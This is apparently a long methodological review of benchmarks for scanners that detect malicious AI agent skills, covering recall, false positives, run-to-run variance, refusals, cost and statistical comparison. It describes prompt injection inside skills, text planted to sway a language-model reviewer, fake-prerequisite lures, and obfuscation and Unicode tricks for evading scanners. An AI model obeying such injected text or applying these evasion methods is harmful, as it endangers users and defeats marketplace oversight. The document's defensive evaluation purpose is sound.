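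Cisco's scanner failed to identify harm in 66 cases, mainly because of truncation. In 39 of them, the instructions exceeded the scanner's size limit and never reached the model. Someone who recorded only the verdicts would have attributed all 66 failures to the model.

Most of the skills in this study did not test encoding, so decoding failures may be more common in a test set with many obfuscated scripts.

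### MalSkillBench results by attack vector

Guo and colleagues report recall separately for code injection, mixed attacks and prompt injection:

| Detector | Code injection | Mixed | Prompt injection | Wild skills | Benign flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% | about 96% | 937 (23.4%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 620 (15.5%) |
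| Cisco Skill Scanner, model mode | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% | 98.2% | 1,465 (36.6%) |

The first three columns appear to cover only the generated skills. AI-Infra-Guard's rates in those columns imply 344 misses, and its recall on wild skills implies another 183, for a total that matches the 527 misses the study reports. The same method gives the approximate figure for Sentry's scanner on wild skills.

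The study's results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest detector reaches 98.4% recall on code injection but "collapses" on prompt injection and attacks on the agent's control. The 98.4% is the overall recall of Sentry's full mode. Its recall is only 2.2 percentage points lower on prompt injection than on code injection, and it stays above 91% on each of the 15 behaviours. AI-Infra-Guard fits the description better, since it misses about a quarter of the prompt injections.

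Sentry has high recall but produces 937 false positives. Cisco's scanner produces even more in its model mode, nearly four times the 384 in its static mode. It adds the model's findings to those from its rules and never removes any, so using a model can only increase its false positives.

Guo and colleagues ran Sentry's scanner with Claude Haiku 4.5 but ran AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4-mini, so the comparison doesn't show whether Sentry's scanner did better because of its design or its model. When building the benchmark, they had also used GPT-5.4-mini to judge which prompt injections worked, so those samples aren't fully independent of the two scanners that used the same model.

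AI-Infra-Guard also has trouble with attacks other than prompt injection. Guo and colleagues suggest that its model has little to analyze when a wild skill consists of a short text and a fake prerequisite. This is consistent with the other study's logs, in which AI-Infra-Guard dismissed some harmful instructions because the package contained no code to carry them out.

### General guard models

Guard models screen text sent to or from a language model for attacks or unsafe content. Guo and colleagues tested whether such models and related defences could also detect malicious skills. They joined each SKILL.md and its scripts into a single text, with these results:

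| Defence | Recall | Benign flagged (of 4,000) | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.9% | 6 | 0.2% |
| MELON | 14.4% | 59 | 1.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26.2% | 1,255 | 31.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 96.0% | 3,478 | 87.0% |
| DataSentinel | 99.7% | 3,979 | 99.5% |
| Attention Tracker | 100.0% | 4,000 | 100.0% |

None of the four classifiers is usable for detecting malicious skills. Attention Tracker flagged every skill, and DataSentinel flagged nearly all of them. Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones. Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged a benign skill but missed seven in eight malicious ones.

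Guo and colleagues explain that the developers built these defences for prompts that resemble jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. A skill is largely a set of instructions to a model, so a detector that treats any instruction as an attack will flag almost every skill. But many malicious skills ask for ordinary-looking operations that don't resemble a jailbreak.

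Combining guard models with scanners for malicious software packages didn't solve the problem. When the researchers counted a skill as flagged if either tool flagged it, one pair caught every malicious skill but flagged every benign one too. When they required both tools to flag it, several pairs had almost no false positives but caught at most 5% of malicious skills.

These results apply only to whole skills, not to the short prompts the defences were made for. A good score on short prompts is also no evidence that a guard model can vet skills.

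### The SkillVetBench judge

Hossain and colleagues describe a language-model judge that reads a skill without running it, scores five kinds of risk, and rates the skill benign, suspicious or malicious. On their set of 100 skills, the judge flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 benign ones.

Because there were so few samples, the researchers' 95% intervals allow for a true miss rate of about 5% and a false positive rate of about 15%, despite the perfect score. The benign skills were also easy to classify because the researchers chose ones with none of the risk indicators they were looking for. A verdict of "suspicious" counted as a detection, as it did in VirusTotal's results on this set.

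Some of the published figures conflict with the perfect score. The comparison with other detectors gives the judge a precision of 96%, but precision must be 100% if there were no false positives. Hossain and colleagues also ran their system with four different judge models, which found vulnerabilities in these shares of the skills:

| Judge model | Skills flagged |
|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% |
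| Llama-3.1-7B | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 35% |

Of the 100 skills, 78 were malicious, so a judge that flagged 95 must have flagged at least 17 benign ones. Either a different model or configuration produced the perfect score, or the studies counted detections differently. Flagging 78 skills isn't evidence of accuracy either, because they may not be the 78 malicious ones.

### Choosing and recording the model

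The models in that comparison are old, but the choice of model still matters with newer ones. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* tested each detector with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. Each cell gives recall, followed by the false positive rate:

| Detector | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 95.1% / 17.8% | 94.1% / 17.6% | 88.1% / 16.6% |
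| SkillSpector | 68.7% / 7.0% | 85.8% / 10.3% | 94.2% / 22.2% |
| Skill-vetter | 93.0% / 6.3% | 92.4% / 7.1% | 94.6% / 30.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.5% / 13.6% | 79.8% / 7.3% | 86.1% / 8.5% |

No model was best for every detector. GPT-5.4 gave SkillSpector its highest recall and Cisco's scanner its lowest. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills than the other models but flagged more than four times as many benign ones.

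Some differences are larger than the overall figures suggest. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 on the wild skills collected by Liu and colleagues. *Surviving the Router* (2026) also found that scanners' results depended strongly on the model they used. For this reason, *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) compared detectors with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

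To make such a test repeatable, evaluators should record the model's exact version, the date, the full prompt, the input limit, the temperature (which controls how much the output varies) and the reasoning setting. In the table above, AI-Infra-Guard ran with Qwen3.6's reasoning switched off because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds. Its three results therefore reflect differences in settings as well as models.

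As with hosted scanners, plain and obfuscated samples should go to a hosted model over the same period, preferably in mixed order.

### Repeated runs

Verdicts can change between runs, even with the same model and settings, because the model samples its output at random. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Users of Cisco's scanner reported that verdicts changed for 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero.

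*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* ran each detector three times with Qwen3.6. The table shows how many skills did not receive the same verdict every time, and how little the overall F1 score on the generated skills varied:

| Detector | Verdict changed, Liu and colleagues' wild skills | Verdict changed, generated MalSkillBench skills | Standard deviation of F1, generated skills |
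|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.3% | 6.3% | 0.009 |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
| Skill-vetter | 33.3% | 11.0% | 0.004 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% | 24.4% | 0.014 |

AI-Infra-Guard's overall score was almost constant on the generated skills, although its verdict changed for nearly a quarter of them. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, recall stays the same if five malicious skills go from flagged to missed and another five go from missed to flagged.

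This variation is a serious problem for matched pairs, because a detector run once on each version may flag the plain skill and miss the obfuscated one purely by chance. Running the detector several times on each version gives a detection rate for both. Comparing two sets of runs on the same plain skill files also helps, because obfuscation can't cause any difference between them.

Repeated runs also help testers estimate how much effort evasion takes. If a classifier flags a malicious skill in 80% of independent runs, an attacker who can submit it three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8³). A marketplace that stores its first verdict for each package removes this advantage for identical copies.

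An evaluator who classifies each skill by majority vote over several runs should say so, because a marketplace that scans each skill once will not get the same results.

### Refusals and missing verdicts

A model trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to classify a sample that contains an obvious attack, or its provider's filter may block the answer, even though classifying an attack is a more acceptable request than writing one. Ordinary models declined most of the requests from Guo and colleagues to write malicious skills, so the researchers had to use a model with its refusals removed.

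How the evaluator counts refusals can reverse the result. Suppose a classifier gives these answers for 100 matched pairs of malicious skills:

| | Flagged | Refused | Passed | Recall, refusals as misses | Recall, refusals left out | Recall, refusals as detections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Obfuscated | 75 | 2 | 23 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% |

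Obfuscation seems to help the classifier if refusals count as misses, but to hurt it under the other two rules. As with failed scans, it is safest to publish the results under each rule, along with the number of benign skills the model refused.

The evaluator should also record refusals separately from timeouts, malformed answers and other failures. On the public leaderboard run by Hossain and colleagues, 79 of 1,299 evaluations (6.1%) ended in an error. Repeating only the failed scans gives those samples an extra chance of detection, so the evaluator should set a retry limit in advance and use it for both plain and obfuscated samples.

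A model can also give a valid verdict for the wrong reason. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill because it lacked risk warnings and didn't ask for confirmation before live trades. These omissions may be worth fixing, but they aren't evidence that the skill is malicious.

### Text written by the attacker

A language-model classifier receives the attacker's text together with its own instructions. An attacker can therefore include text meant to influence the verdict, which Hossain and colleagues list as a limitation of their judge. Such text may not be obfuscated, so evaluators should test it separately from obfuscation.

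A harmless test is to add an instruction to a skill, asking any reviewer to include a particular unusual word in its report. If the word appears in the classifier's own answer, and not just in a quotation from the skill, the classifier has followed an instruction from the file it was supposed to judge. Adding the same instruction to benign skills shows whether the classifier treats any text addressed to a reviewer as malicious.

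Ordinary claims in a skill can also mislead a classifier. In one malicious skill, the attacker claimed that the skill needed a helper program and told users to copy a script from an outside site. DeepSeek-V4 classified this as a normal installation step and reported no threat. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a prompt injection in another case because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions, although the attacker had written the file.

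The risk is greater if the classifier is an agent with tools, because it could act on a malicious instruction while reviewing it. When researchers tested skill-vetter, they let it read and search files but disabled web access and code execution.

### Time and cost

The cost of analysis differs enormously between detectors and models. The ranges below are averages per skill for the three models in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, with costs based on public prices for model use:

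| Detector | Tokens (thousands) | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 8–11 | 22–69 | $0.0004–0.031 |
| SkillSpector | 49–73 | 21–160 | $0.003–0.162 |
| Skill-vetter | 95–176 | 70–137 | $0.001–0.506 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 170–306 | 110–271 | $0.005–0.553 |

At these prices, scanning the almost 900,000 skills that ESET counted would cost about $360 with the cheapest combination and $498,000 with the most expensive. Spending more didn't reliably improve the results. Skill-vetter used the most tokens with GPT-5.4, the model that gave it by far the most false positives.

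Obfuscation can raise these costs even when the classifier reaches the right verdict, so evaluators should record tokens and time for both versions in a matched pair. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a test from April 2026 that measured this on compiled programs. Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover a password from a small program by analysing its code without running it. The researchers made 22 versions, one unprotected and the others protected with different settings of an academic obfuscation tool. Two analyses hung, which left 20 results:

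| Protection | Solved | Cost when solved | Time when solved | Cost when unsolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 of 1 | $0.43 | 2 minutes | – |
| One transformation | 4 of 6 | $0.47–6.00 | 2–25 minutes | about $6 |
| Two transformations | 3 of 6 | $1.08–3.85 | 6–19 minutes | about $3–5 |
| Heavier combinations | 0 of 7 | – | – | about $2–6 |

Another instance of the model supervised the work and stopped most of the unsolved analyses when they were no longer making progress. For these analyses, the last column therefore shows only the cost of the attempt, and a solution might have cost much more.

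The researchers then applied the most aggressive settings to six of the protected versions that the model had solved. The model solved all six again, so the success rate showed no effect, but the total cost rose from $14.14 to $21.24 and the total time from 68 to 109 minutes. One version accounted for most of the increase, costing 4.5 times as much and taking 4.3 times as long as before.

Small differences in cost may be due to chance, since the table has only one result for each version and setting. The unprotected program cost $0.43 the first time and $0.36 the second.

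Recovering a password is also a different task from deciding whether a program is malicious. In some failed analyses, the model identified the structure around the hidden algorithm but not the exact values it needed. That might be enough to recognise a program that steals access keys. But a marketplace scanner would probably have a much smaller budget. With a limit of 55 cents, about the average for the most expensive combination above, the model would have finished only two of the eight versions it solved in the first round.

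## Calculating and comparing detection rates

Recall on a test set is an estimate, and a small set can put it well away from the detector's true rate. In the SkillVetBench test, VirusTotal flagged 15 of 78 malicious skills, or 19.2%. Another 78 skills of the same kinds would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a single rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

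[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of samples, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 15 out of 78, the interval runs from 12% to 29%.

The shorter formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), wrongly gives a margin of error of zero when a detector flags nothing. VirusTotal flagged none of the 19 prompt-injection skills in that test, but Wilson's upper limit for its detection rate is 17%.

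### Matched pairs

Suppose an evaluator has 200 matched pairs of malicious skills, all confirmed to work. The detector flags 150 of the plain versions and 90 of the obfuscated ones:

| | Obfuscated version flagged | Obfuscated version passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain version flagged | 84 | 66 | 150 |
| Plain version passed | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Obfuscation cost the detector 66 detections and gained it 6, so recall fell by (66 − 6)/200 = 30 percentage points. With *b* detections lost and *c* gained, the standard error of the fall is

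√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(72 − 60²/200) / 200 = 3.7 points

The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about 23 to 37 points.

An evaluator who treated the two versions as unrelated groups would get a wider interval, from 21 to 39 points. The evaluator would need about 320 unrelated samples of each kind to match the precision of these 200 pairs.

Readers need all four counts to check the calculation. Recalls of 75% and 45% could also come from 60 detections lost and none gained, or from 110 lost and 50 gained. The fall would still be 30 points, but the margin of error would be 6 points in the first case and 12 in the second. A detector that gains 50 detections is reacting strongly to the obfuscation itself, which the net fall does not show.

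Many studies report McNemar's test instead of an interval. The test uses only the pairs where the verdict changed, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unequally. For 66 losses and 6 gains, that probability is practically zero. For 5 losses and 1 gain, it is 22%, so six changed verdicts provide little evidence. The interval is more useful because it also shows how large the fall in detection may be.

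If the evaluator runs a language-model classifier several times on each version, they calculate the difference between the two versions' detection rates for each pair. The average of these differences is the fall in recall, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs. With 200 skills, *n* is 200 even if the classifier runs five times on each version.

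Near-identical skills reduce *n* further. If the 200 pairs came from 40 templates with five copies each, and the detector treated all copies of a template alike, *n* would be 40 and the interval would run from 14 to 46 points. If campaigns differ in size, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which recalculates the fall many times on random draws from the data. Each draw should select whole campaigns, with all their pairs and variants.

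Keeping only the pairs whose plain version the detector caught, on the grounds that the others had no detection to lose, can exaggerate the effect of obfuscation. In the example, it would turn a fall of 30 points into one of 44 (66 of 150). With a classifier whose verdicts vary between runs, it can show a fall even when obfuscation has no effect. Suppose the classifier flags each skill in 75% of runs, obfuscated or not. If the evaluator runs it once and keeps only the plain skills it flagged, recall on the plain versions is necessarily 100%. Recall on their obfuscated versions will be about 75%, an apparent loss of 25 points.

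### False positives on the same obfuscation

The fall in recall can understate the damage if the detector also starts to flag obfuscated benign skills. Suppose the evaluator gives 200 benign skills the same treatment, and the detector flags 10 of the plain versions and 70 of the obfuscated ones:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 75% | 5% | 70 points |
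| Obfuscated | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The last column shows how much more often the detector flags a malicious skill than a benign one. Obfuscation reduces this difference by 60 points, twice as much as it reduces recall. An obfuscated skill that this detector flags is only slightly more likely to be malicious than one it doesn't flag.

The malicious and benign pairs are separate samples, so the variances of their two changes add. The standard error of the combined loss is therefore the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. To calculate it, the evaluator also needs the changed verdicts among the benign pairs.

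### The mix of levels

Total recall is an average of the recall at each level of concealment, weighted by the share of samples at that level:

total recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious skills at the lowest level, 60% at the middle one and 20% at the highest. If 80% of the samples are at the lowest level, 15% at the middle and 5% at the highest, its total recall is

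0.80 × 90% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 82%

The same detector would have an overall detection rate of 57% with equal numbers at each level, and 62% with the shares that Liu and colleagues reported for their three sophistication levels (15.9%, 77.7% and 6.4%).

Totals from test sets with different mixes can therefore rank detectors in the wrong order. A detector with recalls of 85%, 50% and 10% is worse at every level, but it scores 76% on the 80/15/5 mix, while the better detector scores 57% on an equal mix. Applying the same weights to both detectors fixes this. An evaluator who wants to estimate the share of attacks a marketplace would catch should use weights that match the mix of attacks it receives, if that mix is known. For comparing detectors, any weights will do as long as the evaluator fixes them before the test and publishes the recall at each level, so that readers can apply their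 own.

The test set doesn't need to have the same mix of obfuscation levels as the weights used to calculate total recall. If an evaluator draws 300 samples on the 80/15/5 mix, only 15 are at the highest level. Detecting three of those gives a recall of 20%, with a confidence interval of 7% to 45%. With 100 samples at each level, the interval for the same recall is 13% to 29%, and the evaluator can still calculate total recall by weighting the results 80/15/5.

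Dividing the results more finely leaves few samples in each group. The 3,214 generated skills in MalSkillBench average about 30 for each of its 108 combinations of vector, behaviour and strategy. A recall of 50% on 30 samples has a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 67%. With so many groups, some differences will also look significant by chance. If an evaluator makes 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences exist, there is a 54% chance that at least one will appear significant. Evaluators can reduce this risk by naming the few comparisons that matter before the test and correcting for the number of tests when reporting the others.

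### Wild samples and the full benchmark

VirusTotal's recall in Guo and colleagues' study is 21.6% on all 3,944 malicious skills and 87.9% on the 703 wild ones, which come mostly from a few campaigns that deliver malware. The counts show how the two figures fit together. VirusTotal flagged 851 malicious skills in all, and about 618 of them were wild. It therefore flagged about 233 of the other 3,241, or 7.2%. Wild skills make up 17.8% of the set, so the total is

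0.178 × 87.9% + 0.822 × 7.2% = 21.6%

VirusTotal's overall detection rate of 21.6% depends on how many skills the researchers chose to generate. If they had stopped at 703 and VirusTotal had caught the same share of those, its overall rate would have been about 48%.

The full benchmark, which Guo and colleagues treat as the correction to a misleading wild result, doesn't match any real population of attacks, because its generator was designed to cover every combination roughly equally. The wild result is still a poor guide to attacks of other kinds. To estimate how VirusTotal would handle more attacks like those in the reported campaigns, an evaluator should use the 87.9%. The 7.2% is more relevant to attacks that nobody has yet used widely, and a blend of the two rates is not useful for either purpose.

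Weighting matters even within the wild samples. Guo and colleagues give recall for the four behaviours with at least 15 wild skills. The last column below is the plain average of those four recalls:

| Detector | Data exfiltration (18) | Credential theft (33) | Malware delivery (609) | Privilege escalation (15) | All wild skills | Average of the four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 16.7% | 9.1% | 99.3% | 6.7% | 87.9% | 33.0% |
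| AI-Infra-Guard | 77.8% | 60.6% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, model mode | 77.8% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 87.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 83.3% | 81.8% | 97.0% | 100.0% | about 96% | 90.5% |

VirusTotal's recall is 14 percentage points higher than AI-Infra-Guard's when every skill counts equally, but 45 points lower when every behaviour counts equally. Neither comparison includes generated samples, so the reversal comes from the weights alone. Outside malware delivery, VirusTotal caught only about 13 of 94 wild skills. Estimates for the small groups are imprecise. For example, VirusTotal detected one of 15 privilege-escalation skills, which is compatible with a true recall of up to 30%.

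The ranking also changes less between the wild and full sets than Guo and colleagues suggest. They write that detectors rank "almost oppositely" on the two sets and that Cisco's model mode and VirusTotal lead on wild skills. But the four behaviours in the table already give Sentry's full mode 648 detections out of 703, or 92%, so it must be ahead of VirusTotal. Sentry's full mode and Cisco's model mode have the two highest recalls on the full set, and both are still ahead of VirusTotal on the wild set. The large changes are lower in the ranking, where Snyk's scanner rises from 28.7% to 77.2% and several others fall by 13 to 21 points.

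### Precision when malicious skills are rare

Precision on a benchmark depends on the share of malicious samples in it, which is 49.6% in MalSkillBench. For another share, or prevalence, π, with recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a prevalence of 0.16%. If detectors kept their MalSkillBench rates on a marketplace of that size and prevalence, the results would be:

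| | Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | VirusTotal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 98.4% | 21.6% |
| False positive rate | 23.4% (937 of 4,000) | 0.1% (4 of 4,000) |
| Malicious skills flagged | 154 | 34 |
| Malicious skills missed | 3 | 123 |
| Benign skills flagged | 23,009 | 98 |
| Precision | 0.7% | 26% |

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged skill would need about 1,930 hours to check Sentry's results and 11 hours to check VirusTotal's. The extra work would uncover 120 more malicious skills. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each one could do and who pays the reviewers.

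The verdict of Sentry's scanner still has some value despite its low precision. About one skill in 627 is malicious overall, compared with about one in 150 of those the scanner flags and about one in 30,000 of those it passes. The verdict could be useful for choosing which skills go on to a slower check, though not for blocking them.

To reach 50% precision at the same recall, Sentry's scanner would have to flag no more than 6 of the 4,000 benign skills. Confirming such a low false positive rate also takes a large benign set. When a detector flags none of *n* benign samples, the upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*, so an evaluator would need to test around 1,900 benign skills and get no false positives.

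VirusTotal's 26% precision is based on only four false positives. The Wilson interval for 4 in 4,000 runs from 0.04% to 0.26%, and precision falls from 47% to 12% across that range. Precision also depends on recall, and would be 58% with the 87.9% recall from the wild skills.

All these figures assume that the benchmark's rates hold in the marketplace, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The benign skills in MalSkillBench are popular ones from ClawHub, whereas Liu and colleagues searched registries that index GitHub. ClawHub also uses VirusTotal's results to screen skills, so VirusTotal's false positive rate could be higher on skills that haven't passed that screening.

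Prevalence is uncertain too. The 157 skills are only those that the search confirmed, and Liu and colleagues' higher estimate, which counts skills with dormant triggers, is about 4.2%. For ClawHub, Koc and colleagues report 206 malicious verdicts among 67,453 skills and cite an earlier audit by Koi Research, a security company, that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. Precision would change as follows:

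| Source of the prevalence | Prevalence | Sentry, full mode | VirusTotal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, confirmed skills | 0.16% | 0.7% | 26% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub verdicts | 0.31% | 1.3% | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, with dormant triggers | 4.2% | 16% | 90% |
| Koi Research, ClawHub audit | 11.9% | 36% | 97% |
| MalSkillBench | 49.6% | 80.5% | 99.5% |

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with malicious verdicts on ClawHub, but calling this a recall of 73% would be circular because VirusTotal's results help determine those verdicts.

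F1 also depends on prevalence because it includes precision. On MalSkillBench, Sentry's full mode has an F1 of 88.6% and VirusTotal has 35.5%. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the same recalls and false positive rates give 1.3% and 23%, so the order reverses. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign samples that the detector passes, stays the same at any prevalence because it always gives a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positives equal weight. Few marketplaces would choose that weighting when benign skills outnumber malicious ones by hundreds to one.

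### A results table

A useful results table lets readers apply their own weights and prevalence. This one compares two invented detectors on 300 malicious and 400 benign skills, with Wilson intervals in brackets. Scans without a verdict count as not flagged, and the last four rows show how many there were:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall, level 0 (100 skills) | 90% (83–94%) | 85% (77–91%) |
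| Recall, level 1 (100 skills) | 60% (50–69%) | 80% (71–87%) |
| Recall, level 2 (100 skills) | 20% (13–29%) | 70% (60–78%) |
| False positive rate, plain benign (200 skills) | 2% (1–5%) | 5% (3–9%) |
| False positive rate, obfuscated benign (200 skills) | 3% (1–6%) | 60% (53–67%) |
| Failed scans, malicious | 0 | 3 |
| Failed scans, benign | 0 | 1 |
| Refusals, malicious | 0 | 12 |
| Refusals, benign | 0 | 2 |

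Detector B has much higher recall than detector A on an equal mix (78% against 57%), but it also flags most of the obfuscated benign skills, so much of its advantage at level 2 may come from flagging obfuscation of any kind. A marketplace where honest authors almost never obfuscate their skills could still prefer detector B, but one with many compressed scripts and encoded images probably could not use it. A single ranking of the detectors therefore may not suit every reader.

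If the levels contain matched versions of the same skills, the table should also show how many detections were lost and gained between levels. The intervals for two levels can overlap even when the detection rates differ, because they don't account for the pairing. The number of attempts needed for a first success belongs in a separate table because it depends on the testers as well as the detector.

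The skill-scanner scoreboard skillscan.sh uses a similar layout. It reports recall, false positives and refusals or errors in separate columns, gives Wilson intervals, breaks results down by difficulty, and does not combine the measures into one rank. It is a draft from June 2026 with no named author, although skillscan.sh's *Reproduce* (2026) shows that its code is in the same GitHub account as SkillScan-Security, one of the scanners that Guo and colleagues tested. The front page, skillscan.sh's *Reasoning is the floor for skill safety* (2026), is labelled "not for citation", and some of its scores differ from those on the methodology page. The design is therefore more useful than the scores, which serve below only to illustrate the arithmetic.

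The draft describes its method as preregistered, meaning that the author fixed it before the test, but one part changed. An early prompt for the language models named the three kinds of attack in the test set, which raised recall from 60% to 89% in a comparison on one model. The author then switched to a general prompt and disclosed the change. An outsider can check such a history only if the original plan has a public date and a record of later edits.

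Errors need their own rows in a results table because their effect on the detection rate depends on how a marketplace handles them. In one test on the scoreboard, Cisco's static scanner flagged 10 of 84 malicious skills and returned no verdict on 9. A marketplace that held every failed scan for review would stop 19 of the 84, or 23%. The draft concludes that the treatment of errors makes little difference, based on a recall of 13% with them left out and 12% with them counted as misses.

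According to the methodology page, two language models each flagged 68 of the same 84 skills and agreed on 74. The page describes them as statistically tied, with a McNemar p-value of about 1. The ten disagreements were split evenly, five in each direction, so the paired formula gives a difference of zero with a margin of about 7 points either way. One model could therefore still be several points better than the other.

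## Testing again after the detector has been changed

Developers will usually try to fix a detector after a test shows what it misses. Rerunning only the missed samples is a weak check of the fix, because the developers may have written a rule for each one. A language-model classifier whose verdicts vary between runs would also catch many of those samples without any fix. If it has a 75% chance of flagging each sample in any run, it will miss about 25 of 100 samples in one run and catch about 19 of those 25 in the next.

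A fix generalises if the detector also improves on samples that its developers did not use to make the fix. The weaknesses to test for depend on whether the developers normalised the input, trained the model on obfuscated text or added runtime analysis.

### Normalising the input

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several ways to store what looks like the same text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four standard forms. Form C combines a letter and a separate accent into one character where possible, which leaves the appearance unchanged. Form KC also replaces variants such as full-width letters and superscripts with ordinary characters, so a rule written for a word in ordinary letters will match the same word in full-width letters. But it also turns 10⁹ into 109, and the Consortium warns that it "must not be blindly applied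 to arbitrary text". Neither form changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one or removes zero-width characters.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) recommends detecting look-alike strings by comparing their skeletons. To make the skeleton of ordinary left-to-right text, software separates letters from their accents, deletes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match.

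Skeletons are only for comparison. They turn the digit 1 into a lower-case L, so a scanner that kept only the skeleton would corrupt web addresses and version numbers. The scanner also has to convert the words in its rules to skeletons, and keep the original text for every other check. The order of conversions matters too, because the look-alike table and form KC map 31 characters differently (paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*).

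These methods can cause false alarms and damage text in some languages. So many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike that a check for words that could be mistaken for ones in another alphabet will flag many legitimate words. Deleting invisible characters can change a word's meaning or spelling. Removing the invisible non-joiner from the Persian word for "a letter" turns it into "names of". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without a non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs an invisible joiner to display properly.

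The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends that systems for names and other identifiers allow these characters only where a language needs them. It has narrowed the permitted context for Persian since its *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), so two scanners that follow different editions may treat the same word differently. A retest should include benign skills in languages that need these characters and record the Unicode version.

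Source code needs further care. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) recommends that programming languages treat equivalent spellings of a variable name as the same, but leave text in quotation marks unchanged. It also advises against banning the characters that control writing direction, since programmers need them for code that contains Hebrew or Arabic. Converting line breaks can also mislead a scanner. In one of the standard's examples, an editor displays a comment and a safety check on separate lines, but the compiler does not recognise the character between them as a line break, so it treats both as a comment. A scanner that converted this character to an ordinary line break would wrongly treat the safety check as code that runs.

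Decoding a script before scanning it works only if the decoder supports the format and any key it needs is in the package. In *SkillsMetric*, recall was 38 percentage points lower for encoded payloads than for plaintext commands. If both groups contained similar commands, even perfect decoding would raise recall for encoded payloads by at most about that much, unless the scanner also treated the encoding itself as suspicious.

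Normalisation does not improve detection of samples that state a false purpose in plain prose, because their text needs no decoding. They are still useful in the retest because their results should stay the same. If recall on them rises after a change meant to affect only decoding, something else has changed too.

### Training on obfuscated text

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small language model to classify chatbot requests and replies as safe or unsafe. They used 464,092 texts in Russian and English, including 38,729 obfuscated with eight transformations. They obfuscated both safe and unsafe texts so that the model would not learn to treat obfuscation as a sign of harm.

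The researchers also tested the model on Russian requests with eight transformations, five of which they had used in training. The first row of the table gives the results for the same prompts before any transformation:

| Transformation | Used in training | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols substituted | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
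| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

On average, the model missed 11.3% of harmful requests with the five familiar transformations and 14.1% with the three new ones. This small gap is weak evidence that the training generalises, because two of the three new transformations only change capitals, and the model had trained on random capitals. Informal rewriting is the only new one that differs much from the training set, and the model missed nearly a third of those requests. Some of them may have lost part of their harmful meaning in the rewriting.

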